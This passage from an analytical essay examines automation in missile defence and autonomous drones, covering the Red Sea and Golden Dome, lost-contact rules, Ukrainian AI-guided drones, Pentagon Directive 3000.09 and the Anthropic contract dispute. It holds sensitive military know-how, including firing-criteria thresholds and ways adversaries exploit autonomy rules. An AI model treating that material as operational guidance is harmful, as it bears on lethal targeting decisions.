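The Wall Street Journal, as relayed by TWZ, attributed the losses to a Kuwaiti fighter, citing three people familiar with initial reports. Early speculation had centred on a ground-based missile system. Neither government had confirmed the weapon when Air Data News' *F-15 fighter jet crashed over Kuwait under unclear circumstances* appeared. If the Journal is right, a pilot fired at all three aircraft, and the case is not evidence against automatic missile batteries.

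### What crews could not have done by hand

Since October 2023, warships in the Red Sea have faced the kind of attack that Aegis was built for. Air Force Times reports that the Houthis had tried to attack Navy ships and aircraft more than 200 times by the time of the *Gettysburg* incident. The Navy said that by January 2025 its ships had fired about 220 missiles and 160 main-gun rounds in response. On the first night, 19 October 2023, the destroyer USS *Carney* shot down 15 drones and four cruise missiles over roughly ten hours.

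The Houthis also fired ballistic missiles at ships, which nobody had done in combat before. Admiral Brad Cooper, who then commanded US naval forces in the region, told the television programme *60 Minutes* in February 2024 that a crew had 9 to 15 seconds to decide whether to shoot at one. In January 2024 a cruise missile got within about a mile of the destroyer USS *Gravely* before the ship's Phalanx gun destroyed it. At 300 metres a second, a missile covers that mile in about five seconds.

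In one night in April 2024, Iran attacked Israel with about 170 drones, more than 30 cruise missiles and more than 120 ballistic missiles. The ballistic missiles took about 12 minutes to arrive, so an officer who considered 120 of them in turn would have had six seconds for each. Several countries helped defend Israel, and Israel's military said that the defenders stopped 99 per cent of the weapons. Collins (2026), the general who directs the US Missile Defense Agency, told Congress that its systems had saved thousands of lives in a year of combat. Any such estimate depends on guesses about where the missiles would have landed, and this one comes from the agency that develops the systems. But even a small fraction of that number would far exceed the number of people killed in the Patriot accidents of 2003.

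No crew could have tracked these missiles and steered interceptors into them without computers. It is less certain that computers had to decide when to fire, because the Navy has generally not said which modes its ships used. Drones leave a crew much more time. A ship's radar mounted 20 metres above the sea can detect a drone flying at 100 metres from about 60 kilometres away, and at 50 metres a second the drone takes 20 minutes to arrive. The same crew could sensibly have let the ship fire automatically at ballistic missiles while requiring a person to approve firing at each drone.

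### When holding back costs lives

On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft fired two Exocet missiles at the frigate USS *Stark* in the Persian Gulf. The crew had tracked the aircraft but did not expect an attack, because Iraq was at war with Iran, not the United States. The ship's Phalanx gun was on standby. Both missiles hit, and 37 sailors died. In automatic mode, the gun might have saved them, but it would also have endangered the friendly and neutral aircraft that flew over the Gulf every day. Just over a year later, the captain of the *Vincennes* had good reason to fear making the same mistake.

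Hesitation can do harm even when nobody has chosen a firing mode. In January 2024 an attack drone reached Tower 22, an American base in Jordan, as a friendly drone was returning, and nobody fired an interceptor. The explosion killed three soldiers and wounded more than 40, according to Gopalaswamy and Dant. A faster weapon would have helped little if the crew could not tell the two drones apart. Automatic fire might have destroyed the friendly drone, but in this case that would have been a much less serious mistake than letting the attack through.

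Whether automatic firing or human approval of each shot is better depends on what else is in the sky. A ship alone at sea during a missile attack loses little by switching to automatic. If its own aircraft are returning through the same airspace, the crew can narrow the automatic sector, give the pilots a corridor to fly in, or go back to approving each shot. Each of these slows the defence or leaves a gap in it.

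### Golden Dome

Golden Dome is the American plan to defend the whole country against ballistic, hypersonic and cruise missiles and drones. General Michael Guetlein, who directs it, expects a first capability by the summer of 2028. In *Statement by General Michael A. Guetlein, Director of Golden Dome for America* (2026), he puts the total cost at about $185 billion by 2035.

Officials have said more about automation than about its limits. In March 2025 Major General Frank Lozano, who then ran the Army's missile programmes, described how the Army would automate operators' work, partly so that it would need fewer soldiers (Defense News, *Army looks to artificial intelligence to enhance future Golden Dome*, 2025). The Army would list what each operator does, identify the data behind each action, write down how a person decides and then code software to do the same. At certain "trigger points"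 the software would have to return the decision to a person.

The method is sensible, but its safety depends on what triggers the handover to a person. If the software hands over only when it is unsure, it would not have saved the Tornado, because Patriot misclassified the aircraft and gave the crew no sign of doubt. It would be safer to base triggers on outside facts, such as a nearby airliner route, a fault in the identification equipment or a friendly aircraft due home.

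The Golden Dome industry briefings of August 2025 included slides on an "AI-Enabled Fire Control Concept", but Defense One's *New Golden Dome details emerge from industry day* (2025) reports that officials did not explain what it would mean in practice. The often-repeated remark about moving people from "in the loop" to "on the loop" came from Dan Wald of the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, speaking at a neighbouring conference. He expected the crew needed for a decision to shrink from a dozen people to two. Lisa Porter, a former senior Pentagon official, went further and argued that the system must make decisions without human input (Sherman, 2025, *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says*).

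Guetlein told a Senate subcommittee in April 2026 that the programme would automate its defences and use AI to get "a better fire control solution". Senators pressed him on cost, funding and deterrence, but not on who would approve a shot (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2026). His clearest statement on this came on 14 September, when he said that control can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime, but that the system can hand more of the work to computers as an attack speeds up (quoted in Gopalaswamy and Dant).

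How much automation the system needs depends on the layer. Suppose an enemy missile's engines burn for 180 seconds, sensors need 45 seconds to form a firm track, and an interceptor in orbit has to cover 500 kilometres at 4 kilometres a second. The interceptor's flight takes 125 seconds, which leaves people 10 seconds to decide. If the warhead then coasts through space for 20 minutes, people have much more time, but if 300 warheads arrive together, they have an average of only four seconds for each. Porter's argument is therefore strong for orbital interceptors and very large attacks, and weak for a single missile or a stray aircraft. The orbital layer may never be built. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Leader Questions Feasibility Of Space-Based Interceptors* reports that Guetlein now regards it as optional and dependent on price.

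Gopalaswamy and Dant, who support the programme and write from an industry point of view, ask who decides that the threat has accelerated, and what happens once an enemy learns what makes the system switch. They exaggerate when they complain that the government has bought sensors and interceptors but not the decision-making that connects them. Guetlein told the senators that 11 companies were building the command software together, and DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) reports that the first large tests concentrated on that software and on new links between sensors and weapons. But none of these announcements sets out the rules under which the software may fire.

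One suggested model is Israel's Home Front Command, which can warn the public within seconds of a radar detection because people wrote and rehearsed the rules beforehand. The rehearsal is worth copying, but a false launch can destroy an airliner, whereas a false siren only sends people to a shelter.

The use of Patriot in 2003 is a closer precedent. Its crews began the war using procedures designed for a heavy missile attack and kept using them even as many friendly aircraft flew overhead. A rule for Golden Dome would have to specify which officer can increase the automation and under what conditions the system must return to requiring human approval.

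## Keeping control when communications fail

A captain's veto works only if it reaches the weapon, as does an officer's approval for a drone 50 kilometres away. An opponent can break the link by jamming the radio, attacking the computers at either end or destroying the headquarters. Anyone who gives a person the final say therefore has to decide what the weapon does when that person can't answer.

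### Why opponents attack links and command posts

If one headquarters directs fifty launchers, attacking the headquarters is usually less work for an enemy than hunting down all fifty. Watling warns that concentrating analysts and computers in higher headquarters exposes them to long-range weapons. He proposes dispersing them, but small, scattered teams need software to do much of the staff's work. Attacks on command posts therefore push a force towards automation even for decisions that are not urgent.

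China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), have a theory of victory based on such attacks. Engstrom (2018), in *Systems Confrontation and System Destruction Warfare*, surveyed PLA writings for RAND, an American research organisation. PLA authors describe modern war as "systems confrontation", a contest between two networks of forces rather than between individual units or weapons. They aim to win through "system destruction warfare", which means paralysing the other side's network even if most of its forces survive. These ideas draw partly on the American-led campaigns against Iraq in 1991 and in Kosovo in 1999.

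Most of these authors divide a network into five component systems. The example targets below come from Freese's *Emulating China’s Systems Confrontation Warfare Concept for U.S. Army Training* (2025).

| Chinese component system | What it does | Nearest grid here | Examples of American targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | Directs the force | Command grid | Corps command posts, joint headquarters |
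| Firepower strike | Attacks from land, sea, air and space | Effects grid | Artillery, warships, airfields |
| Information confrontation | Attacks enemy networks and protects its own | Effects grid, and defence of the links | Satellite communications, tactical radios |
| Reconnaissance intelligence | Finds and watches targets | Sensor grid | Drones, intelligence units |
| Support | Supplies and maintains the force | No separate grid | Ports, supply routes |

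Engstrom lists four ways to paralyse such a network. Planners can cut the flow of information, disable an essential capability such as reconnaissance, destroy the sites that make up a whole network (which takes many accurate strikes), or upset the enemy's timing. For example, if a launcher is destroyed just before its orders arrive, the enemy has to notice the loss, find another launcher and start again.

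Freese adds an order of attack, starting with command, followed by advanced weapons, support and finally morale. Jamming and cyber attacks may be the main effort, with missiles in support. *System Destruction Warfare and the PLA* (Wuthnow, 2026) lists the same five systems and describes a newer Chinese idea of using big data and AI to assess and target an opponent's network. Freese and Wuthnow both cite Engstrom, so their agreement on the five systems isn't independent confirmation. Engstrom stresses that many of the capabilities were still aspirations. The writings are good evidence of what the PLA wants to attack, but much weaker evidence of how well it could do so.

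### Four choices when contact is lost

A force that loses contact can stop, carry out its last order, let a local commander decide, or let a machine continue within limits.

| Choice | What speaks for it | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Nothing attacks without a current human decision | The enemy can halt an attack by jamming it, and a defence that stops lets missiles through |
| Carry out the last order | Other units know what to expect | The situation changes and nobody can cancel the order |
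| Let a local commander decide | A person on the spot can respond to what has changed | The commander sees only part of the battle, and may misread it |
| Let a machine continue within limits | It works where no person can be, and jamming does not stop it | It may misidentify a target, and nobody can correct it |

Forces have often made mistakes by following their last orders after circumstances changed. In January 1815, a British army attacked New Orleans two weeks after negotiators in Ghent signed a peace treaty, because the news had not yet crossed the Atlantic.

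Local commanders have both caused such dangers and averted them. In October 1962, American ships dropped practice depth charges near a Soviet submarine that was off Cuba and out of contact with Moscow. By one crew member's account, the captain ordered the crew to ready a nuclear torpedo, and another officer talked him out of using it.

The older an order is, the more likely it is that the commander would now cancel it. Suppose that in each hour there is a 2 per cent chance of something happening that would make the commander do so. After an hour, the chance that the commander would still want the order carried out is 98 per cent, but after a day it is only 62 per cent. Over the last 20 seconds of a drone's flight, the chance of such an event is about one in 9,000. Letting a weapon finish an attack that has already begun is therefore much easier to justify than letting it search for hours.

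A force can treat weapons and decisions differently when communications fail. For example, when a ship loses contact with its headquarters, interceptors already in flight can continue, the captain can decide on new shots, and attack drones that have no target yet can return.

### Command autonomy and delegated autonomy

In his paper for CNAS, Robert Work argues that American forces must expect to be struck first and to fight for periods without contact with higher headquarters. He proposes "command autonomy", which delegates decisions to the units doing the fighting. It resembles the self-synchronization of network-centric warfare, but has to work while the links to the commander are down.

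Within that approach, "delegated autonomy" is permission to choose and carry out a course of action when communications fail. A commander can grant it, along with a stated objective, to people, machines or mixed teams. When a machine has this permission and acts on data from its own sensors, Work calls it "delegated machine autonomy", which he expects to become more common over 20 years.

Command autonomy relies on a shared picture, which is a weakness because an attack on the network stops that picture from updating. Units that start with the same picture then gradually form different ones. Watling advises treating the network as an aid that may disappear at any time, designing it to fail gradually and predictably, and planning operations to regain connections when they matter.

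### What mission command asks of a subordinate

Work's scheme extends mission command, in which a superior states the aim and leaves the method to subordinates. Some of this carries over quite well to machines. A commander can give a drone a destination and let its software choose the route. Software does not panic, and engineers can test it in the same situation a thousand times before anyone relies on it.

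Understanding the aim is harder. Suppose the order is to stop supplies from reaching a town, and the road is full of refugees in lorries. A lieutenant who has lost contact will understand that the general does not want those lorries destroyed, though the order never mentioned refugees. A drone's image software may only be able to classify them as lorries. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025) reports that Ukrainian companies train small models on small datasets so that the models run on cheap chips. Larger models can infer much more of an order's purpose, but they need more computing power than an expendable drone usually carries.

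A commander can leave a good deal unsaid when giving orders to people. For a simple machine, somebody has to write down every condition that would make a sensible lieutenant stop, and nobody will think of some of those conditions until afterwards. A lieutenant can also refuse an unlawful order and answer for the decision in court. Twenty drones running the same software may well all make the same mistake, which is unlikely with twenty lieutenants.

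Some research suggests that a tradition of initiative may help the United States against an authoritarian opponent. Wuthnow describes a PLA culture of micromanagement and consensus decisions. *The Transformation of the Chinese People's Liberation Army into a 'World-class Military'* (2025), from the German research institute SWP, finds that Xi Jinping's centralisation runs counter to the mission command that PLA doctrine itself prescribes. But Wuthnow was briefing an American military course and listed mission command among "our advantages". A tradition of initiative also helps only if units still practise it, and officers who have had constant guidance and live video for years may also struggle when communications fail.

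### Ukrainian drones that finish an attack

Most of the evidence on machines that keep operating within limits after losing contact comes from the war in Ukraine. A pilot normally steers a small attack drone by radio while watching video from its camera, so jamming can ruin the attack in its last seconds.

Terminal guidance is meant to cover those seconds. Usually, the pilot flies the drone towards a target and selects it, and software then keeps the drone pointed at the target even if the link fails. *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026) reported in June that pilots still flew the drones by hand and that software steered only the final part of the flight. *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets* (Litnarovych, 2026) gives the length of that part as several hundred metres. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers 500 metres in 18 seconds.

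CSIS found that autonomous navigation raised the success rate from between 10 and 20 per cent to between 70 and 80 per cent, so that one or two drones could do the work of eight or nine. These figures are roughly consistent, since one success takes about seven attempts on average at a 15 per cent success rate and 1.3 at 75 per cent. A large improvement is plausible, but its exact size is uncertain. The study relied on interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, who have a commercial interest in good results. It also counted landing within a "reasonable radius" as success, rather than requiring a hit on an exact point, and it isn't clear that the two kinds of drone faced similar targets, weather and jamming.

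These drones were rare in 2024. Ukraine began buying 10,000 with AI that year, about one for every 200 of the nearly 2 million drones it built. Breaking Defense (2025) reported an estimate by Kateryna Bondar of CSIS that Ukraine wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025, about a million. The article's forecast of "easily a twelve-fold increase in killing power" looks too high. If half of a fixed number of drones became four times as likely to hit, there would be two and a half times as many hits.

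By 2026 the technology had spread to longer-range weapons such as the Hornet, a drone that can fly more than 200 kilometres. A defence source told Janes (2026) that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets against targets inside Russia in three months, and that most of the strikes used AI guidance and targeting. RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, judged that Russian jamming had failed to keep pace, and described drones with autonomous guidance as immune to jamming.

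A drone is immune to jamming only once it no longer needs its pilot. If the pilot still has to find and choose the target, jamming before then can prevent the attack. AI targeting can also fail. A pilot whose unit had tested it told Euromaidan Press that it was "still raw, unfinished tech" and worked poorly on vehicles moving over uneven ground. CSIS reports that such software recognises targets at about 1 kilometre on average in combat and up to 2 in the best conditions, and that developers have to keep updating the models as the enemy changes its camouflage.

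The same pilot expected wider use of drones that trail a fibre-optic cable. Radio jamming doesn't affect signals sent through the cable, so the drone's pilot can stay in control until impact. The cable limits where the drone can go, but within those limits a commander can avoid jamming without giving software any more control.

### A chosen target or a selected one

When a pilot chooses a lorry and the drone's software follows it for 18 seconds, a person has decided to attack it. The software may still lose the lorry behind smoke and lock on to a different vehicle, much as a radar can swap the identities of two aircraft whose paths cross. When a drone searches a road and attacks whatever its software classifies as a military lorry, no person has chosen that vehicle. Both drones may have the same camera and chip, and an observer on the ground could not tell them apart.

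The Hornet shows how hard it is to classify a weapon from public descriptions. Janes describes "autonomous detection, tracking, and engagement of targets". A Russian military blogger quoted in Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* says that the drone patrols roads at low altitude, identifies its target and attacks. But the Ukrainian unit in the same report credits its pilots with such strikes, and the blogger could not have seen whether a pilot approved them.

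In an intermediate case, the operator approves a target that only the AI has detected. A Ukrainian soldier told Radio Svoboda that the AI may put a box around a target a kilometre away when the operator cannot see it at all. An operator who approves that box is like the fighter pilot who fires on a computer's label alone.

In the best-known claimed case of drones selecting targets without a person, ten drones reportedly cut their own communications during a test near Chasiv Yar in mid-2024, searched for Russian soldiers and killed some of them. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), the claim comes from one drone developer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, and the Ukrainian government has not confirmed it. Outsiders may never be able to check the claim, because drones without a link may leave no operator's log or video.

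The journal adds that Ukraine prohibits AI in the final stage of an interception. That seems to conflict with the defence ministry's own account, in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026), of long-range drones switching to autonomous control for the final approach. The ban may cover the decision to attack but not the steering.

CSIS wrote in March 2025 that people still made engagement decisions. In June 2026, its *Defining Autonomy* found that nobody had yet fielded a system that does everything from planning its route to choosing how to strike, though Russia had come closest. A single secret test would not contradict either statement. Still, the trend towards autonomy is fairly clear. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) describes Russia as moving step by step towards autonomous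 decisions at the front. *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reports President Zelenskyy's warning that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027.

### Swarms

A swarm is a group of drones that exchange information and divide the work among themselves. Many drones flying at once are not a swarm if each has its own pilot. In December 2024 Ukraine attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi using dozens of ground robots and small drones but no infantry. People steered all of the machines remotely. According to CSIS, Ukrainian swarms were still small experiments in early 2025.

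Drones waste fewer weapons when they can coordinate. If four drones each pick one of four equally attractive targets at random, they will attack an average of 2.7 different targets, because some will pick the same one. Drones that can share their choices will cover all four.

Cooperation between drones also changes what a person can approve. 3DTested's *China reveals 200-strong drone swarm* describes a Chinese swarm that reportedly keeps cooperating after losing contact with its operator, though this is weak evidence of what it could do under attack. Even with a perfect link, one operator who spent ten seconds on each of 200 drones would need about 33 minutes. In practice, the operator would approve a task and let the swarm assign search areas and targets and replace lost drones.

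People therefore exercise most of their control through what they set before launch. Some of those settings depend on communications more than they appear to.

| Set before launch | What it prevents | What can weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Attacks where nobody has checked for civilians | Jammed navigation, if a drone does not know it has left the area |
| Duration | Attacks long after the situation has changed | A period so long that the order goes stale |
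| Target type | Attacks on other kinds of object | Classification errors that nobody can correct |
| Number of attacks | Endless repetition of one mistake | Jamming between the drones, which stops them keeping a common count |

If twenty drones share a limit of four attacks and lose contact with one another, each may calculate that all four attacks remain, and together they could exceed the limit. It is safer to arm four drones for one attack each and let the other sixteen only search.

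Recalling the group is similarly difficult, because the message needs the link that has just failed. A time limit works without a link. A commander can also require the group to keep receiving permission to continue, so that the attack ends if the messages stop, but then the enemy can end it by jamming them. A short time limit may be enough for a group hunting radars in empty desert. Near a town, requiring continued permission is worthwhile even though jamming will stop some attacks.

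Asia Society's *PLA Watch 14* (2026) reports that China's PLA has made drone warfare part of its regular annual training, and that recent swarm tests emphasised control by a single soldier. McCauley's *Achieving Victory Through Quantity* (2026) summarises a March article in the PLA's newspaper that bases its case for quantity on Lanchester's square law, a simple model in which a force's strength grows with the square of its numbers. By that rule, 100 drones fighting together have a strength of 100², or 10,000. If jamming splits them into ten groups of ten that fight one after another, the total is 10 × 10², or 1,000. The case for quantity therefore depends on the links within the swarm, and system destruction warfare would work against a Chinese swarm as well as an American one.

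Some writers want to loosen the limits further. An article in War on the Rocks contrasts today's systems, which do tasks such as hunting air defence radars in a defined zone, with ones that would, within five years, choose their own missions. Its example is an unmanned submarine that notices an enemy ship and decides to shadow it. Shadowing is reversible, but it could still alarm another nuclear power, and nobody ashore would know it had begun.

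### A rule for lost contact

An order that a person must approve every attack doesn't settle what a drone will do when communications fail. Suppose the drone finds a missile launcher, requests approval and gets no answer. One officer could read the order as forbidding the attack, while another could say that the commander approved it by sending the drone to hunt launchers. An article in Small Wars Journal describes a similar ambiguity in the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which requires "appropriate" human judgement but leaves some doubt about what that means when communications are jammed.

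A usable rule has to define lost contact, since a two-second gap is different from an hour's silence. It also has to distinguish between finishing an attack and starting one. For example, it might let a small attack drone continue towards a vehicle the pilot has chosen, but forbid the drone to pick another if it loses sight of the first. The rule should also specify when this permission expires, where the drone then goes, and who reviews the situation once the link returns.

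The enemy will study how the weapons behave. If the weapons stop whenever they lose contact, the enemy will jam them. If they are then free to choose targets, jamming may make them more dangerous to everyone nearby, including civilians.

If a weapon is allowed to do more after losing contact, a unit that finds approval too slow can also exploit the rule by switching off the radio. The drones near Chasiv Yar reportedly cut the link themselves. The safer rule is that losing contact never adds to what a weapon may do. A commander who wants drones to select targets without a person would then have to authorise this before launch and accept responsibility for it as an autonomous attack, even if the link never fails.

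## Setting limits in orders, policy and law

A commander who lets a drone choose its own targets has to express that permission as instructions the crew can follow and numerical limits the drone's software can check. National policy and the law of armed conflict restrict what the commander may permit, but they leave much for the commander to decide in the order.

### From rules of engagement to firing criteria

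Rules of engagement set out when and how a force may use its weapons. Political leaders and senior commanders issue them, and can make them stricter than the law but never looser. American standing rules let a unit defend itself against a hostile act or a show of hostile intent. An officer may be able to judge intent from an aircraft's behaviour. Before a computer can apply the rule, somebody has to define hostile intent in terms of speeds, heights and distances that a program can measure.

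Commanders can tighten or loosen the rules more quickly by changing the weapon control status. Besides "tight" and "free", described earlier, the status can be "weapons hold", under which crews may fire only in self-defence or on a specific order. It is easy to confuse with the emergency order "hold fire". A commander can set the status separately for different threats, for example free for ballistic missiles and tight for aircraft.

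For attacks on ground targets, commanders also set approval levels based on how many civilians the staff expects to die. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American air commanders needed Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld's approval for any strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. That July, The New York Times reported that they had proposed more than 50 such strikes and that he had approved them all.

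### An order for a defended zone

Suppose a missile battery defends a port that has a fuel depot. Open sea lies to the north-west, and a town and an airliner route lie to the south-east. Here is an invented example of the order the zone commander might give.

| Line | Order | Whom or what it binds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keep the port open. Losing an airliner would be worse than losing the depot. | Person |
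| 2 | Weapons tight for all aircraft and missiles. | Person |
| 3 | Automatic fire only over the sea, between west and north, within 30 km, from 22:00 to 04:00. | Software |
| 4 | Automatic fire only at objects that are faster than 250 m/s, lower than 100 m, closing, and silent when queried. | Software |
| 5 | At most two interceptors per object and eight in any hour, unless an officer releases more. | Software, until the officer acts |
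| 6 | Go back to human approval if the identification equipment fails a test or the link to other radars drops for 30 seconds. | Software |
| 7 | Go back to human approval before any friendly aircraft enters the sector. | Person |
| 8 | An officer orders every other shot, after a radio warning if time allows. | Person |
| 9 | Return fire at launch sites: the battery commander approves if the staff expects no civilian deaths, the zone commander up to five, the theatre commander above that. | Person |

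Lines 2 and 4 are meant to express the same rule, but they don't quite match. "Weapons tight" requires positive identification as hostile, but the software can't recognise hostility, so it checks four measurements instead. By signing line 4, the zone commander accepts that an object meeting all four counts as hostile in that sector at those hours. If the computer fires on a friendly jet that meets them, the mistaken judgement was the commander's.

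Line 4 does not quite cover a missile flying at 240 metres a second, so an officer has to decide whether to engage it. With the radar height and interceptor from the earlier examples, the officer has about 76 seconds, which is enough to look at the track and use the radio. Line 5 can leave much less time. Its cap of eight interceptors covers four missiles, and if a fifth arrives within the hour at 850 metres a second, the officer has 7 seconds to release more. A commander who expects larger attacks should raise the cap beforehand.

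Line 7 depends on somebody knowing that an aircraft is on its way. Observers on the *Gettysburg* believed that every friendly jet had landed. With the flight schedule, the software could apply line 7 by itself, but its accuracy would depend on how current the schedule was. Line 1 has no number, but the staff needs it to choose the numbers in line 4, and the duty officer will need it when something happens that no other line covers.

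### The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

An American commander can give an order like this only for weapons the Pentagon has cleared for such use. Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, first issued the governing text, Directive 3000.09, in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sorts weapons by whether a person or the weapon selects the target, but it bans no type of weapon.

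| Class | What the weapon does | Example | Senior review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected | Drone that homes on a lorry its pilot chose | No |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | Selects and engages by itself, but an operator can stop it | Phalanx gun in automatic mode | No for certain defensive uses, otherwise yes |
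| Other autonomous | Selects and engages without further intervention | Drone that hunts radars after losing its link | Yes, unless it only uses non-lethal means, such as jamming, against equipment |

The definition of a "specific target group" largely determines whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous or autonomous. A particular formation of tanks is a specific target group, but a model of tank is not. A drone ordered to attack one column is therefore semi-autonomous, while the same drone ordered to attack any T-72 in the valley is autonomous.

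The directive requires designers to leave the people who command and operate a weapon "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This standard is looser than keeping a human in the loop, and the directive doesn't define "appropriate". There is a case for leaving the term vague, because a level of human judgment that suits a close-in gun would be reckless for a bomber. But the vagueness also means that an outsider can't tell whether a weapon has met the standard.

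Other parts of the directive are more exact. One requires a weapon to finish its engagements within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or get input from an operator. A drone that has left its area and lost its link can't get that input, so it must stop. The directive doesn't specify whether a drone must stop if it loses its link while still within its area and time limit.

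Senior officials review the weapon twice. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs check the design, the testing plans, the risk to people and objects other than the target, and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research, and the three officials check that test results support the plans. They also need evidence that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves in unintended ways.

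The directive's exemptions from senior review cover most of the weapons described in the section on air defence. A supervised weapon is exempt if it defends a crewed ship or a staffed base against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, and if it targets only "materiel" (equipment). A crewed aircraft appears to count as equipment. A battery that defends a base in automatic mode may therefore need no review, although a Patriot battery in that mode killed a Navy pilot in 2003. The directive also doesn't cover mines or cyber weapons.

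The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". A legislative text reproduced in AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* requires the defense secretary to give notice of such waivers. According to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the Pentagon has said little about how it has applied the directive to specific weapons.

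### A revision that was due in September

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). No new version appears to have been published by early December. A Military Times report of 16 September on a congressional hearing still cited the 2023 text.

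A week after the order, Democratic senator Gallego (2026) warned Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in a letter about the danger of a rushed rewrite. He asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or left operators less able to exercise judgement. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for an update that keeps the existing framework.

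Congress may set its own limits. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes a draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June. It would put the review process into law and make the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" more specific. Operators would have to be able to supervise and stop a system, the system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets, and the Pentagon would have to keep a register of failures and near misses. The targeting records would probably help most, because an investigator could then see what the crew saw. But the draft assigns much of the testing to an office whose proposed budget the Pentagon had cut by two-thirds. The House version left more to the Pentagon, and in the summer Liang considered it uncertain whether the Senate text would get through Congress.

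### Software that shapes a strike without being a weapon

Directive 3000.09 doesn't apply to systems "that are not weapon systems", so decision-support software such as Maven falls outside it. Picking out possible targets for an operator is one of the functions the directive lists for semi-autonomous weapons. The designers of a missile system that does this have to meet the directive's standards for testing and for clear displays, but the designers of a planning system that does it for a hundred missiles don't have to.

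CSIS proposes treating the kill chain as a weapon system. This would help less than it seems to, because semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review, and Maven would be exempt too if a person still selected each target. But Maven would have to pass realistic tests against an enemy trying to fool it, and give operators clear feedback on its condition.

*AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports on the September hearing, which dealt with this gap. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," said Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, suggested asking whether a system relies on statistical inference, what happens when it fails in a particular environment, and whether anyone can audit its decisions afterwards. Those questions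 apply equally to a missile and a target list, so asking them would close the gap without a debate over what counts as a weapon.

### The January 2026 strategy and the dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 promotes faster adoption of AI. It calls for an "AI-first" force that redesigns its work around what current AI can do, Oliverio reports. One of its projects is to develop AI agents for battle management, from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. The strategy also aims to put new commercial models into service within 30 days of their public release, which leaves little time to learn where they fail.

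The strategy also changed the terms for suppliers. On 9 January Hegseth told the department to require them to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, whose model Claude was already part of Maven, refused to drop contract terms that barred the Pentagon from using its models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance within the United States. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) dates the Pentagon's rejection of these terms to 27 February. That day Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. Liang calls the measures unprecedented for a prominent American technology firm.

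Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California suspended the measures, and in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation.

Anthropic argued that today's models aren't reliable enough to run such weapons. The Pentagon answered that it had no plans for either use, but that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. Both had a reasonable point, since a company knows more than its customer about how its model fails, but voters can't remove the company's executives. However, neither the law nor Directive 3000.09 bans fully autonomous weapons, so "any lawful use" covers them whatever the Pentagon planned in February. A limit in one company's contract is also a weak safeguard, because the customer can find another supplier.

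Trump's June memorandum turned the Pentagon's position into general policy, requiring that no company be able to block or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on. *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, interprets it as ordering an end to contracts with AI companies that want to limit government use. The memorandum's text is a little narrower. It targets companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with the policy, and it allows exceptions of up to a year.

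### A command for autonomous warfare

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's 12th combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). It would bring the services' separate drone efforts under one four-star headquarters. Under a memo of 30 November, the Pentagon is to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and the command should begin operating by 1 October (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, DefenseScoop). A new combatant command needs authorisation from Congress, but according to the memo, if Congress doesn't pass a law, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

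The approved mission covers building unmanned systems cheaply and in large numbers, and the wording Vincent quotes doesn't mention human judgement. Directive 3000.09 would still bind the command. It requires the services to design and test weapons properly, and combatant commanders to use them only as tested. Hegseth wants this command to have "service-like authorities", so one headquarters could hold both duties, as Special Operations Command already does. Faults found at the front could then be fixed sooner. But the headquarters under pressure to field drones quickly would also be testing them, so the outside review would matter more.

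### What the law asks of those who plan and decide

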